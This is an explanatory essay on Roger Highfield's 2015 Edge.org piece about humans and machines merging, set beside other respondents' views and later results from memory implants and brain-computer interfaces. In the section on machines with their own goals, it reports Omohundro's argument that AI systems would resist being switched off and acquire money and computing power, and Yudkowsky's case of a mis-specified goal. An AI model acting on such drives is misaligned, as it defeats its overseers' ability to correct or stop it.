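# Roger Highfield's 2015 essay "From Regular-I to AI"

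## What is the essay, and what does it say?

Roger Highfield's *Between Regular-I And AI* (2015) is a seven-paragraph essay of about 430 words on how human and machine intelligence may come to mix. Highfield, a British science writer, wrote it for the website Edge.org in response to the site's 2015 question for scientists, writers and artists: "What do you think about machines that think?" He answers that people and machines are slowly merging, as people incorporate devices and machines become more brain-like. Future thought, he
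 argues, will lie on a continuum from ordinary human intelligence to AI. "Regular-I", which he never defines, is his wordplay for the human end.

### Highfield and the Edge question

Highfield came to the subject as a journalist trained in science. His Oxford doctorate was on how neutrons scatter from thin films, and according to his website he was the first person to bounce a neutron off a soap bubble. He joined The Daily Telegraph in 1986, became its science editor two years later, and edited New Scientist from 2008 to 2011. In 2015 he was Director of External Affairs at the Science Museum Group, which runs the Science Museum in London and several other British museums. He later became the group's Science Director. He has never worked as an AI researcher, though he co-wrote a 2012 paper in the journal Neuron on the structure of human intelligence.

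John Brockman, a literary agent who ran Edge as a kind of salon, asked the question. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02015* (2015), a new question had gone out every January since 1998. Each drew more than a hundred short essays, which Brockman collected in a book. The series ended in 2018, when Brockman announced in Edge (2018) that he had run out of questions after twenty years. He traced the idea to the artist James Lee Byars, who in 1968 telephoned well-known intellectuals live on Belgian television and asked each for a question that mattered to their thinking. The format favours quick, suggestive answers over worked-out arguments, which matters when looking for evidence in Highfield's essay.

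Brockman's prompt for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) opened with AI risk, the possibility that AI causes serious harm, up to human extinction or the loss of human control. He wrote that the old philosophical dispute about whether computers can "really" think had given way to a newer one about how to deal with the AIs that many people believe already exist. He took the word "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Brockman wrote that such machines could pose "existential risks", meaning threats to the survival or the whole future of humanity, and that these might lead to what the astronomer Martin Rees called "Our Final Hour". He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had recently warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human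 race".

The rest of the prompt asked whether AIs would want civil rights, what kind of government they would choose for us, and "Or is 'their' society 'our' society?" Highfield quotes none of this and doesn't name Bostrom, Rees or Hawking, but his essay reads most naturally as a reply to the last question. Brockman also told respondents to leave science fiction alone, and "The Borg", the half-machine people of Star Trek, was among the examples he wanted no more of. Highfield still wrote about half-machine people, though his are hospital patients.

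The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who also answered that year (Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*), recalled that contributors did not see the other responses before they submitted their own. So the worried "techno-futurists" of Highfield's first sentence are people in the wider debate, and any agreement or disagreement between his essay and the others is accidental.

The answers were online by 16 January 2015, when the Süddeutsche Zeitung ran a first selection in German, according to Edge's archive of press coverage. The 186 answers total 131,500 words, an average of about 700 each, and Highfield's is well below that average. HarperCollins published the collection on 6 October 2015 as a 576-page book, Brockman's *What to Think About Machines That Think*.

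The essay is titled "Between Regular-I And AI" on Edge and "From Regular-I to AI" in the book's table of contents, which appears in Perlego's *What to Think About Machines That Think*. Other essays were also retitled for the book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, excerpted 32 of the essays when the book appeared, and its *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* includes a note that the book titles differ from the online ones. For instance, the book drops "2014" from the start of the title of Omohundro's piece.

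The newer title comes from the essay's last words, but it is slightly misleading on its own. "From regular-I to AI" can suggest a journey that leaves human intelligence behind. In Highfield's sentence the phrase describes a range, as in "from red to violet", and "Between" makes that clearer. The account below follows the Edge text.

### The argument, step by step

Highfield begins by saying that techno-futurists have worried for decades about the "doomsday moment" when electronic brains and robots become as smart as people. He challenges the assumption behind this fear, an "'us and them' divide" that treats humans and machines as separate kinds of thing, but does not ask how likely the moment is. He calls the divide "pervasive", which is a claim about how people talk. He gives no evidence for it, though Brockman's prompt, which refers to "their" society and "our" society, is a fair example.

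Highfield describes a milder fear than the prompt does. He writes about machines catching up with us, while Bostrom's term refers to machines that have far surpassed us. The essay never mentions the second case, and the difference matters a good deal to whether merging people with machines would be any comfort.

Highfield says people argue endlessly about human consciousness and about the "possibilities and perils of a purely artificial intelligence". His modest thesis is that a blend of the two is "yet another possibility that deserves more attention". In the essay, this blending runs in both directions, with devices going into people and machines becoming more like brains.

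Highfield begins his evidence with people. "Millions of primitive cyborgs walk among us already," he writes. A cyborg is a living being with working technological parts, and his examples are people with pacemakers, contact lenses, insulin pumps, and cochlear and retinal implants, which send signals to the nerves of hearing and sight. He adds "brain pacemakers", electrodes that stimulate regions deep in the brain and that, by his count, were easing the symptoms of tens of thousands of people with Parkinson's disease.

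All of this could be plainly observed in 2015. The argument depends on the word "cyborg", which here covers both contact lenses, which have no electronics and come out at night, and brain stimulators, which change how neurons fire. None of the listed devices thinks; they help a heart, a pancreas, an ear or an eye, and the one in the brain treats the symptoms of a disease. They show that people will readily accept machinery into their bodies, which is some support for the thesis, but they leave open whether intelligence can blend in the same way.

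Highfield then says that none of this should surprise anyone, because humans have been augmenting themselves since they first picked up sticks and flints. He points to his employer's collections, which run "from difference engines to smartphones" (Charles Babbage designed the difference engine, a mechanical calculator, in the nineteenth century). He concludes that because people have always put new inventions to use, smarter machines need not bring "a world of us or them" and will add to what humans can do.

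That sentence is the most important in the essay. It starts with an observation about the past, which a museum is a good place to make, and then draws the analogy that thinking machines will be to us what flints and calculators were. Highfield joins the two halves with "so that", as if the second followed from the first. It follows only if a thinking machine remains something a person picks up and uses. The people he is answering doubt that it will, and he offers no argument to persuade them.

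He then turns to what laboratories were working on at the time:

- exoskeletons, to help infirm people walk;
- implants through which paralysed people can control prosthetic limbs;
- "digital tattoos", stamped on to the body to gather physiological data or to connect the wearer with the cloud or the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects that exchange data.

The implants are brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The list reports research under way in 2015, so it is again observation, but any suggestion that the research will succeed is a forecast.

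In the fifth paragraph, Highfield turns from repairing the body to improving the brain. He writes that some researchers are looking for ways to increase people's mental powers with electronic add-ons, or "smartware". He names one project, the Restoring Active Memory program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. He says it aimed to reverse the damage from a brain injury, using implants that sense a memory deficit and restore normal function.

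This example is about repair, so it does not support Highfield's claim of a move from healing to enhancement. Restoring a memory to normal is different from raising one above normal, and Highfield cites no project that had attempted the latter. A device that can restore memory might be a natural starting point for one that enhances it, but the move to enhancement would then be a prediction, and Highfield describes it in the present tense as if it were already happening.

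The sixth paragraph considers the machine's side of the merger. Highfield concedes that "they work in a quite different way to our brains at present". Grammatically, "they" refers to the memory implants in the previous paragraph, but the rest of the sentence makes clear that he means artificial intelligences. He writes that these "could become more like our own as time goes by", thanks to research such as the Human Brain Project, a large European effort to simulate the brain on computers; the Virtual Physiological Human, a programme to build computer models of the human body; and "neuromorphics", or neuromorphic computing, which is hardware whose design imitates neurons and their connections.

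Highfield hedges this forecast. He also leaves an important point vague, which is whether machine minds would resemble ours in how they work or in what they want. Every project he names concerns how brains and bodies work, but a machine with neuron-like circuits might work as we do without sharing any of our goals.

He closes the paragraph with experiments in which neurons grown in a laboratory controlled robots and flight simulators. These reverse the pacemaker example, because the living part serves the machine. Like the pacemaker, they are an observation, and Highfield says only that there "have been attempts".

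Highfield concludes by predicting that "within a few decades" people will find it harder to distinguish a human from a thinking machine, which he attributes to a "creeping, organic transhumanism". Transhumanism is the idea that people can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. By calling it "creeping" and "organic", Highfield drops the "should". He describes a long run of separate medical and technical advances that need no campaign behind them, and he never urges anyone to join in.

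He does share something with the transhumanists, though. According to the anthropologist Abou Farman (Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*), the movement's core claim is that the mind reduces to something more fundamental than its biochemistry, which transhumanists call information. Highfield's last sentence suggests a similar view. He calls brains "the meat machines in our heads" and speaks of "the substrate of future thoughts", meaning whatever physical material the thinking runs on. If thoughts can run on different substrates, a mind that is part tissue and part silicon is not especially puzzling. Many scientists would accept that thoughts can do so, but Highfield assumes it in a debate he has just called endless.

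Highfield ends the essay with two predictions. The first is that "within a few decades" it will be difficult to tell people and machines apart. The essay dates from January 2015, so this points to the late 2030s or later, and the prediction is not yet due. He doesn't say what the test would be, whether conversation, appearance or something inside the skull. The second prediction is larger and has no date. He writes that "eventually" many of us will no longer rely solely on our brains to think, and that thoughts will arise at some point along what he calls "a rainbow of intelligences".

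Highfield's qualifiers are easy to miss. He says "many of us", so some people would stay as they are, and "solely", so the brain would still be in use. His rainbow also has two ends, and he never predicts that pure AI will disappear from it, however crowded the middle becomes. But he grows more confident between the sixth paragraph, where AI "could" become more like us, and the seventh, where it "won't be so easy" to tell the two apart. Nothing between the two statements justifies the change.

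### What Highfield leaves out

Highfield doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe or predict when machines will be as smart as people. He doesn't discuss what goals such machines would have, or value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people value. He doesn't call for regulation or a research programme, and the closest he comes to a recommendation is the remark that blending "deserves more attention".

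Highfield himself uses the word "perils", and the essay does not deny that AI is dangerous. It leaves that debate open and presents a blend as "yet another possibility" beside the ones already under discussion. The museum paragraph goes further, saying that smarter machines do "not mean a world of us or them", which a reader could fairly quote on its own as reassurance. But that statement rests on the analogy with tools, and the essay gives no other argument that the people in its first sentence are wrong to worry.

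## Where does it sit among the other respondents' views on AI risk?

Highfield was one of at least five contributors who answered Brockman's question by describing a merger of people and machines. The other answers range from warnings of extinction to denials that machines can think, and his is among the calmer ones. The most systematic attempt to sort the answers is Kumon and Hagi's *AIをどう見るか* ("How Should We View AI?", 2016), which classified the views of 192 contributors for the Japanese research institute NIRA.

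### A count of the answers

Kumon and Hagi's team divided the essays among its members, who coded each one on four questions: what kind of AI the contributor had in mind, whether it would be achieved, whether its effects on society would be good, and what people should do about it. The team then settled the codes over several meetings. "Weak" AI meant a system good at a particular function, such as calculation. "Strong" AI had general abilities at a human level, and "super" AI surpassed people and might have free will.

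| Question | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Kind of AI imagined | strong 37%, weak 26%, super 15%, other 23% |
| Will it be achieved? | yes 56%, no 17%, neutral 16%, other 11% |
| Effect on society | optimistic 35%, neutral 24%, pessimistic 13%; the rest fit none of these |
| What to do | promote AI 34%, be cautious 31%; the rest chose resistance or fit no category |

These are shares of 219 entries, not 192 people, because Kumon and Hagi counted anyone with several specialisms once under each. A physicist who also ran a software company would have counted twice.

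Optimists outnumbered pessimists by nearly three to one but were well short of a majority, and almost as many entries favoured caution as favoured pressing ahead. Respondents who imagined more powerful machines tended to be more cautious, and 44% of those with superhuman AI in mind favoured caution. Highfield wrote about machines becoming as smart as us but no smarter, which may partly explain his calm.

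Kumon and Hagi also counted combinations of the four codes. The most common was weak AI, achievable, optimistic, promote, with 19 entries. Highfield's entry is in the next most common, which differs only in having strong AI and has 16 entries, or 7.3% of the total. The six most common combinations cover only 59 entries, about a quarter, so there was hardly a typical answer.

The label fits Highfield only in part. "Optimistic" is fair, since he expects smarter machines to enhance what people can do, but "promote" has very little support. Kumon and Hagi's appendix summarises what each contributor in these groups thought on each question, and Highfield's entry for what people should do is blank. They explain that where a contributor was silent, they inferred an answer from the whole essay, and that they did not check the results with the contributors. Here the inference goes too far, because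 Highfield wanted people to pay more attention to blending, which falls short of urging anyone to build AI.

"Strong" and "achievable" are doubtful too. Under "strong", the appendix lists only the remark that the division between humans and AI will be bridged, which isn't a level of ability. Under "achievable", it lists DARPA's memory programme, but even an implant that successfully repairs memory is no evidence that anyone can build a machine with general human-level intelligence.

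The scheme's underlying problem was that it had no category for human-machine hybrids. Kumon and Hagi put three other writers on the subject, Marcelo Gleiser, Dimitar Sasselov and Maria Spiropulu, under weak AI, even though they summarised Gleiser's idea of AI as "cyborg type" and Sasselov's as a hybrid of brain and machine. They put Clifford Pickover, who predicted a complete merger, under super AI. They put the physicist Sean Carroll, who by their summary thought that a brain properly joined to a computer might calculate at a supercomputer's speed, under strong AI with a neutral and cautious outlook. The scheme did have an "Other" category, which would have suited all of them better.

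Highfield's group is also mixed. It includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who saw no need to worry about AI, and Omohundro, who expected badly designed AI systems to resist being switched off. Readers can conclude from the count that Highfield sounded hopeful and that hopefulness was common, but they would need to read the essays for a more detailed comparison.

### Other essays about merging

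Gleiser, a physicist at Dartmouth College, is the closest match to Highfield. In *Welcome To Your Transhuman Self*, Gleiser (2015) lists pacemakers, as Highfield does, and adds titanium joints, hearing aids and athletes' carbon-fibre legs. But he thinks the merger has already happened and much of it is mental. His main example is the phone left at home: "Without your cell phone you are no longer you." People also define themselves through the personas they construct on Facebook, he writes, and scientists use computers to tackle problems that nobody could have formulated before. These examples do more than Highfield's list of implants to connect machines with thinking, but they also make "transhuman" mean something very ordinary.

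Gleiser also directly addresses the fear that electronic brains will soon surpass ours and leave us at their mercy, and he asks whether its premise is wrong. Perhaps, he suggests, the future of intelligence is "not outside but inside the human brain", and we will become superintelligent ourselves. Highfield offers blending as another possibility alongside purely artificial intelligence. Gleiser suggests that blending might replace purely artificial intelligence, but he gives no reason why people who enhance their own brains would stop building separate machines.

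The Harvard astronomer Dimitar Sasselov arrives at almost the same phrase as Highfield by a very different route. In *AI is I*, Sasselov (2015) writes that in the long term "there is no question of us versus them". He is thinking on an astronomical timescale. He argues that no living species seems equipped to outlast its planet and its star, and that our brains and bodies are already approaching their limits on this planet, so we need AI to survive in "some sort of hybrid form of biology and machine". Highfield never claims that we need AI, and his hybrids are patients who become hybrids through ordinary medicine.

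Sasselov is also more careful about the short term. He notes that AI systems already control things in the real world and sometimes fail. He thinks the pitfalls would be easy to avoid if AI develops more like evolution than like a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water turning to ice. He believes progress is slow and incremental, but he at least makes clear that his confidence depends on this. Highfield calls his own version of transhumanism "creeping" and doesn't consider what would follow if machines advanced faster than that.

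Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, accepts half of Highfield's picture and rejects the other half. In *Towards The Emergence Of Hybrid Human-Machine Chimeras*, Spiropulu (2015) foresees "human-born beings augmented with new machine abilities". But she insists that a thinking machine cannot be a copy of a human, because nobody yet knows how the brain works, and that human intuition is difficult and perhaps impossible to replicate. Highfield hoped that large brain projects would make AI more like us, whereas on Spiropulu's view the change would mostly be people taking on machine abilities.

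She is less comfortable about where this leads. Augmentation might go so far that thinking becomes "irrelevant and strictly speaking unnecessary", and augmented people might then make better servants for ordinary thinking people than machines ever did. It is hard to tell how seriously she means this, but she says plainly that she worries more about people who stop thinking than about smart machines taking over. Highfield's "many of us" also implies a society divided between people who think partly with machines and people who don't, and he doesn't discuss how the two groups would get on.

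Pickover (2015), a writer of popular books on mathematics and physics, goes much further than the other respondents in *We Will Become One*. He starts from the idea that thought is a pattern, so a big enough assembly of moving bicycle parts could in principle have a mind. Highfield's phrase "the substrate of future thoughts" depends on a similar idea, but Pickover states it explicitly and develops its consequences. He writes that our organs will turn to dust, our "Elysian essences" will survive, and computers or hybrids will surpass humans "in every area". He imagines the hybrids solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He includes the superhuman case that Highfield leaves out, and finds it delightful.

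Two other essays come close to Highfield's without describing a blend. In MIRI's excerpt from one of them, the software artist Scott Draves predicts a symbiosis between people and computers. He argues that when complex cells, multicellular bodies and brains evolved, the old system survived and the new one worked with it, and he expects the same to happen here. He expects the two kinds of mind to cooperate but stay separate, whereas Highfield expects the boundary between them to blur. Draves's history also offers little reassurance, since cells can survive inside a body even as it sacrifices a great many of them.

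The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whom MIRI also excerpted, gives the best evidence for Highfield's claim that machines enhance us. After a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, players practised with chess programs, the standard of play rose, and talented young people from small communities could compete with players from the best chess centres. Unlike Highfield's pacemakers and retinal implants, the programs enhanced people's thinking, and they required no surgery. However, the most worried contributors were thinking about a different sort of machine from a chess program, which has no goals beyond the game.

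Omohundro recalled that contributors wrote without seeing one another's answers, so several people brought up the hybrid independently. This suggests that the idea was already familiar among scientists and science writers in early 2015, which would qualify Highfield's complaint that it "deserves more attention".

### Machines with goals of their own

Kumon and Hagi noted that Nick Bostrom, Martin Rees, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, all connected with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, were in the minority. They had coded all four as neutral or pessimistic about AI's effects and as cautious or opposed in their response. They added that a majority vote is a poor way to settle a question whose consequences could be irreversible and affect everyone.

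These contributors had in mind a machine that remains separate from people and is better than they are at getting results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, sets out the reasoning most fully in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). He starts from the premise that what a sufficiently powerful mind wants is probably what will happen. He then draws on the philosopher David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. A mind can have an excellent picture of the world and still prefer almost anything, so making it smarter will not by itself make it kind.

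Yudkowsky also argues that designers can't simply train an AI to be good. He imagines showing one pictures of happy, smiling people as examples of what to value. At first it makes people smile, and the method appears to work. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The designers get what they programmed, which was not quite what they wanted, and they may have only one chance to get it right. He says none of this depends on superintelligence arriving soon.

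In his answer for Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point by distinguishing "being better at making decisions" from "making better decisions". A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips could invent wonderful technology and use it to turn all available matter into paper clips. Russell wanted researchers to work on value alignment, and he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from what they do. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner values coffee, without starting to want coffee too.

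Russell saw reasons to hope for a solution. Books and films record a vast number of human actions and people's attitudes to them, he pointed out, and companies have strong economic reasons to solve the problem before they sell robots for the home. A machine could also be built to be uncertain about human values and averse to risk, so that it would consult people before doing anything serious. Both his worry and his remedy concern a machine's goals. Highfield hoped that AI would become more like us, but he looked to research on brains and bodies, and nothing he mentions would give a machine human preferences.

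Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, is more tentative than his reputation might suggest. He thinks machines will probably surpass us one day, but that we have little information about when. He also thinks that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take less time than reaching human level, and that the outcome could be the best or the worst thing in history. He allows that there may be an easy solution, and mainly asks for more research on how to control such a system. If he is right that the second step will be quick, superintelligence would soon follow Highfield's "doomsday moment", when machines draw level with us.

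Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replies in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) to people who think that machines could never control humans. He writes that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, so if we give up our position as the smartest, we might also give up control. The machines would not need to be malicious, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose nest is in the way.

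Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, comes closest to contradicting the argument Highfield draws from his museum. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) calls AI a "meta-technology", a technology that can develop further technologies, perhaps without human help, which flints and difference engines cannot do. If Tallinn is right, we can learn rather little about AI from the long record of people putting inventions to use. He prefers the precedent of LA-602, a report that Manhattan Project scientists prepared six months before the first nuclear test to establish whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight.

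Omohundro (2015) belongs only partly in this group. His essay, *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, argues that most AI systems will achieve their goals better if they avoid being turned off, copy themselves, and acquire money and computing power. He calls these tendencies "rational drives" and expects them to cause harm unless designers build in human values. Yet he rejects the idea that very powerful systems would be impossible to control, because they must obey physics and mathematics. He points out that even a computer the size of the universe could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key in the time since the Big Bang. This is a good argument about keys, but a system that can't find a key may still be able to get it by tricking someone who knows it.

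Rees, the astronomer whose phrase "Our Final Hour" appeared in Brockman's prompt, expected machines eventually to replace organic minds. In Highfield's rainbow of intelligences, human minds remain part of the range. On Rees's view, they would eventually disappear from it, and a blend of human and machine intelligence would be a temporary stage.

### Contributors who thought the fear misplaced

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), the roboticist Rodney Brooks called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". He argued that people see a machine perform one task well and credit it with the competence of a human who could do the same. An algorithm could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it had no model of a baby's structure and might have given a collage of body parts the same label. This was a fair account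 of the systems of 2015. Brooks also thought people were grossly overestimating what machines would do in the next few decades.

Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, is blunter in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), where he declares that machines cannot think and that the idea of worrying about them or regulating them is "just plain silly". The writer Nicholas Carr, on his blog Rough Type (2015), expects thinking machines to keep doing what their programmers want and says that the coldness of their thinking "complements the heat of our own". This is close to Highfield's view of machines as enhancement, but Carr reaches it by stressing how unlike us they are.

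In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepts that physical processes can produce reasoning, so he has no objection in principle to machines that think. According to Kumon and Hagi's summary, he compared alarm about AI to alarm over the year-2000 computer bug, and expected progress to be slow enough for the law to keep up, as it had with cars.

In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the biologist Mark Pagel (2015) argues that self-interest belongs to things that evolved to survive and reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. Omohundro's reasoning avoids this objection, because a machine with a goal it can't achieve while off has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value its own existence. Pagel concedes that machines forced to compete for electricity or fuel could become self-interested, though he thinks people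 would have to set that in motion.

All of these contributors justify their calm with a claim about machines: that they can't think, that they lack desires or that they will improve slowly. Highfield makes no such claim, and he even expects AI to become more like human intelligence. He bases his reassurance entirely on what people have done with earlier inventions. Evidence that machines are becoming more capable therefore directly weakens Brooks's case but barely affects Highfield's, partly because he committed himself to so little.

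Some contributors were more concerned about harm that had already begun. The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in MIRI's excerpt, warns that AI can analyse the digital trail everyone leaves, and cites research in which about four Facebook "likes" were typically enough to tell whether someone was straight or gay. His warning applies to Highfield's essay more directly than any warning about superintelligence. Highfield's "digital tattoos" would add data from the body to that trail, but he doesn't mention who might read it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist and an economist, worry about handing decisions to machines that aren't intelligent enough to make them, a danger that would arise well before any machine became too intelligent.

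MIRI chose 32 of the essays, including those by Anderson, Brooks, Russell, Schank and Yudkowsky. It selected computer scientists and software engineers because it works on "de novo AI", or AI built from scratch, so Highfield, who is neither, is absent. The contributors it chose agree with each other no more than the rest do. Kumon and Hagi did find AI specialists and technology executives more positive than other contributors, but they also noted that AI could bring these people business.

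The book's closing essay came from Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind. They wrote for Edge that human-level AI was not imminent and would take a generation of researchers, leaving some time for questions of safety and ethics. They thought the media's doomsday images were overdone, and they hoped AI would augment people's collective ability to learn from data. That hope is close to Highfield's idea of enhancement, though it doesn't call for an implant.

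## What has become of the technologies it relied on?

Since 2015, surgeons have implanted many more devices in people, and some can now turn attempted speech into text. Nearly all of these devices still treat an illness or injury. Machines have also become much more like people in conversation, but this came from training them on human writing, and the brain projects in which Highfield placed his hopes contributed little.

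### Brain pacemakers and memory implants

Of Highfield's examples, deep-brain stimulators have aged best. He wrote of tens of thousands of Parkinson's patients with them. The DBS Think Tank, an annual meeting of specialists, estimated in *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* that 208,000 devices had been implanted worldwide by 2020. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, from the September 2025 meeting, gives a total of at least 300,000. Both totals include devices for conditions other than Parkinson's, and they count every device ever implanted, so the number of people now living with one is lower. Medtronic, a large manufacturer, reports 185,000 patients of its own over more than thirty years in *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS and BrainSense™ Electrode Identifier*.

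The newest stimulators also sense brain activity and adjust their pulses in response, whereas ordinary ones deliver the same pulses all day. Medtronic won European and American approval for its adaptive version in 2025, and more than 1,000 patients had received the treatment by October (Medtronic, 2025). The company calls this the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology ever. That is fair on a broad definition, though the devices give patients better control of their symptoms rather than letting them operate a computer with their thoughts.

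DARPA's Restoring Active Memory program matters more to the essay because it was the only project Highfield named in support of improving the mind. The two teams that did the main human experiments recruited people with severe epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to help doctors find where their seizures began.

*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 25 of these patients. Each studied lists of twelve nouns, did some arithmetic as a distraction, and then tried to recall the words. Over at least three sessions without stimulation, a computer learned which patterns of brain activity tended to come before a word that the patient later remembered. In later sessions, the computer triggered half a second of stimulation whenever it estimated the chance of remembering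 a word at below 50%.

Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word than they were to recall comparable words without stimulation. Stimulating other areas brought no improvement. Patients normally recalled about three words from a list of twelve, so the 15% relative gain amounts to less than one extra word per list. The computer's predictions were only modestly better than guessing, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

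A larger follow-up, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023), found a similar effect. It tested 47 patients, 14 of whom had contributed data to the earlier paper. The system worked as intended in 34 of the 47, who recalled 10.4% more on lists with stimulation than on lists without it. For the other 13, a labelling error had scrambled the data from which the computer learned, so their pulses came at effectively random moments. This accidental comparison group showed no gain, which supports the idea that timing matters, though the direct comparison between the groups did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

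Position seems to have mattered even more. The gain was 28% where the electrode was near white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, and about 1% elsewhere. Doctors had placed all of these electrodes to locate seizures, so an implant designed for memory might do better.

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the second team's more ambitious attempt to supply the brain with its own code for a successful memory. The team recorded cells in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, while patients memorised and matched images. They built a mathematical model that predicted how cells in one part would fire in response to cells in another when a memory formed properly. Then they delivered the predicted pattern as electrical pulses while the patient studied a new image.

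The program's most striking figures come from its smallest group, the eight patients described in Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). Their short-term memory scores rose 37% over baseline, and 35% in a harder test on photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes before.

The same laboratories' later results are more mixed. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022), Roeder, Riley and colleagues studied 25 patients and concluded that those with an earlier brain injury benefited more than the rest. Their combined figures show little difference, however. Memory improved by 14.8% in patients with no earlier injury, 15.8% in those with repeated milder injuries, and 14.1% in those with serious injuries. Mismatched or random patterns made the seriously injured patients' scores about 15% worse.

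In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) then tried fixed stimulation patterns for particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools, in 14 patients. Stimulation made a significant difference in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and more than a third of those differences were for the worse. Nearly all the gains were in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

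The program fell well short of the restored memory that Highfield described. It improved scores on short tests in hospital, after which surgeons removed the electrodes. A 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, still describes memory implants as "largely exploratory". Another from the same year, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, argues that better implants will need electrodes, control hardware and neuromorphic chips designed together. Such a design would combine the two halves of Highfield's essay, though the brain-like chip would be part of a medical device rather than a mind of its own.

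The closest thing to the device he had in mind came from outside the program. *Brain implants revive cognitive abilities long after traumatic brain injury* (Bai and Erickson, 2023) describes how Stanford used deep-brain stimulation, tailored to each patient, to treat people with moderate to severe brain injuries. One patient, Gina Arata, had been unable to concentrate well enough to read since a car accident in 2001. The implant improved her focus, memory and mood.

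All of this work is restoration. The closest to enhancement is the 2022 study by Roeder and colleagues, in which 12 of the 25 patients had normal memory on standard tests. But stimulation helped them less than it helped patients with impaired memory, and they too had severe epilepsy. Also, doing better on a laboratory task with stimulation than without it does not mean having a better memory than other people.

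The shift from healing to enhancing is still a prediction. No implant is known to have raised a healthy person's mental abilities above the normal range. The evidence for devices worn outside the head is somewhat stronger. In 2022 Shrey Grover, Robert Reinhart and colleagues at Boston University reported that four days of weak electrical stimulation through the scalp improved older people's recall of word lists for at least a month. But the participants received the stimulation as a treatment and weren't using a machine to help them think.

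### Brain-computer interfaces

Highfield mentioned implants that would let paralysed people control prosthetic limbs. Progress has been real and, recently, fast. The number of users is hard to establish and depends heavily on the definition. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, identified 80 people across 112 studies. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, from October 2026, cites one earlier review that counted 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with wider criteria that counted 214 patients.

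Company and national figures are more current. The Chinese trade outlet 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) ("Brain-Computer Interface Implant Patients in China Reach 120") reports, citing Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, that in November 2026 about 120 people in China had implants that had been in place for more than a month. Elon Musk's company Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Its competitor Synchron had implanted devices in ten people by November 2025. Together that makes about 160, excluding university trials, compared with the 300,000 deep-brain stimulators.

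In March 2026, China's regulator approved an implant made by Neuracle, the world's first invasive brain-computer interface cleared for clinical use, according to Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (2026). It reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove that lets people with a spinal injury at the neck grasp things. A paralysed patient in Shanghai became the first to receive a commercially approved implant, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026), and doctors had written twelve prescriptions for Neuracle's system by November.

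Neuralink's implant lets people operate computers. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, whom Vance profiles in *The Merge*, uses it to move a cursor, and its first participant with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, uses it to type. In November 2026 American regulators let the company begin a pivotal trial, the large late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains unapproved and doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

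The most impressive results are in speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* concerns a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined a trial in 2023. He could barely speak intelligibly, and communicated at about seven words a minute through expert interpreters or about six with a head-controlled mouse. Surgeons implanted four small grids, with 256 electrodes in total, in his brain. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024 that he could then converse at about 32 words a minute, with software identifying 97.5% of his words correctly.

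This man is a better example of blending than anything in Highfield's essay. When he tries to speak, software works out the likely sounds from the activity of his neurons, and a language model helps choose the words that best fit them. The sentence on the screen is partly the machine's work, but the machine only helps him express a thought he already has.

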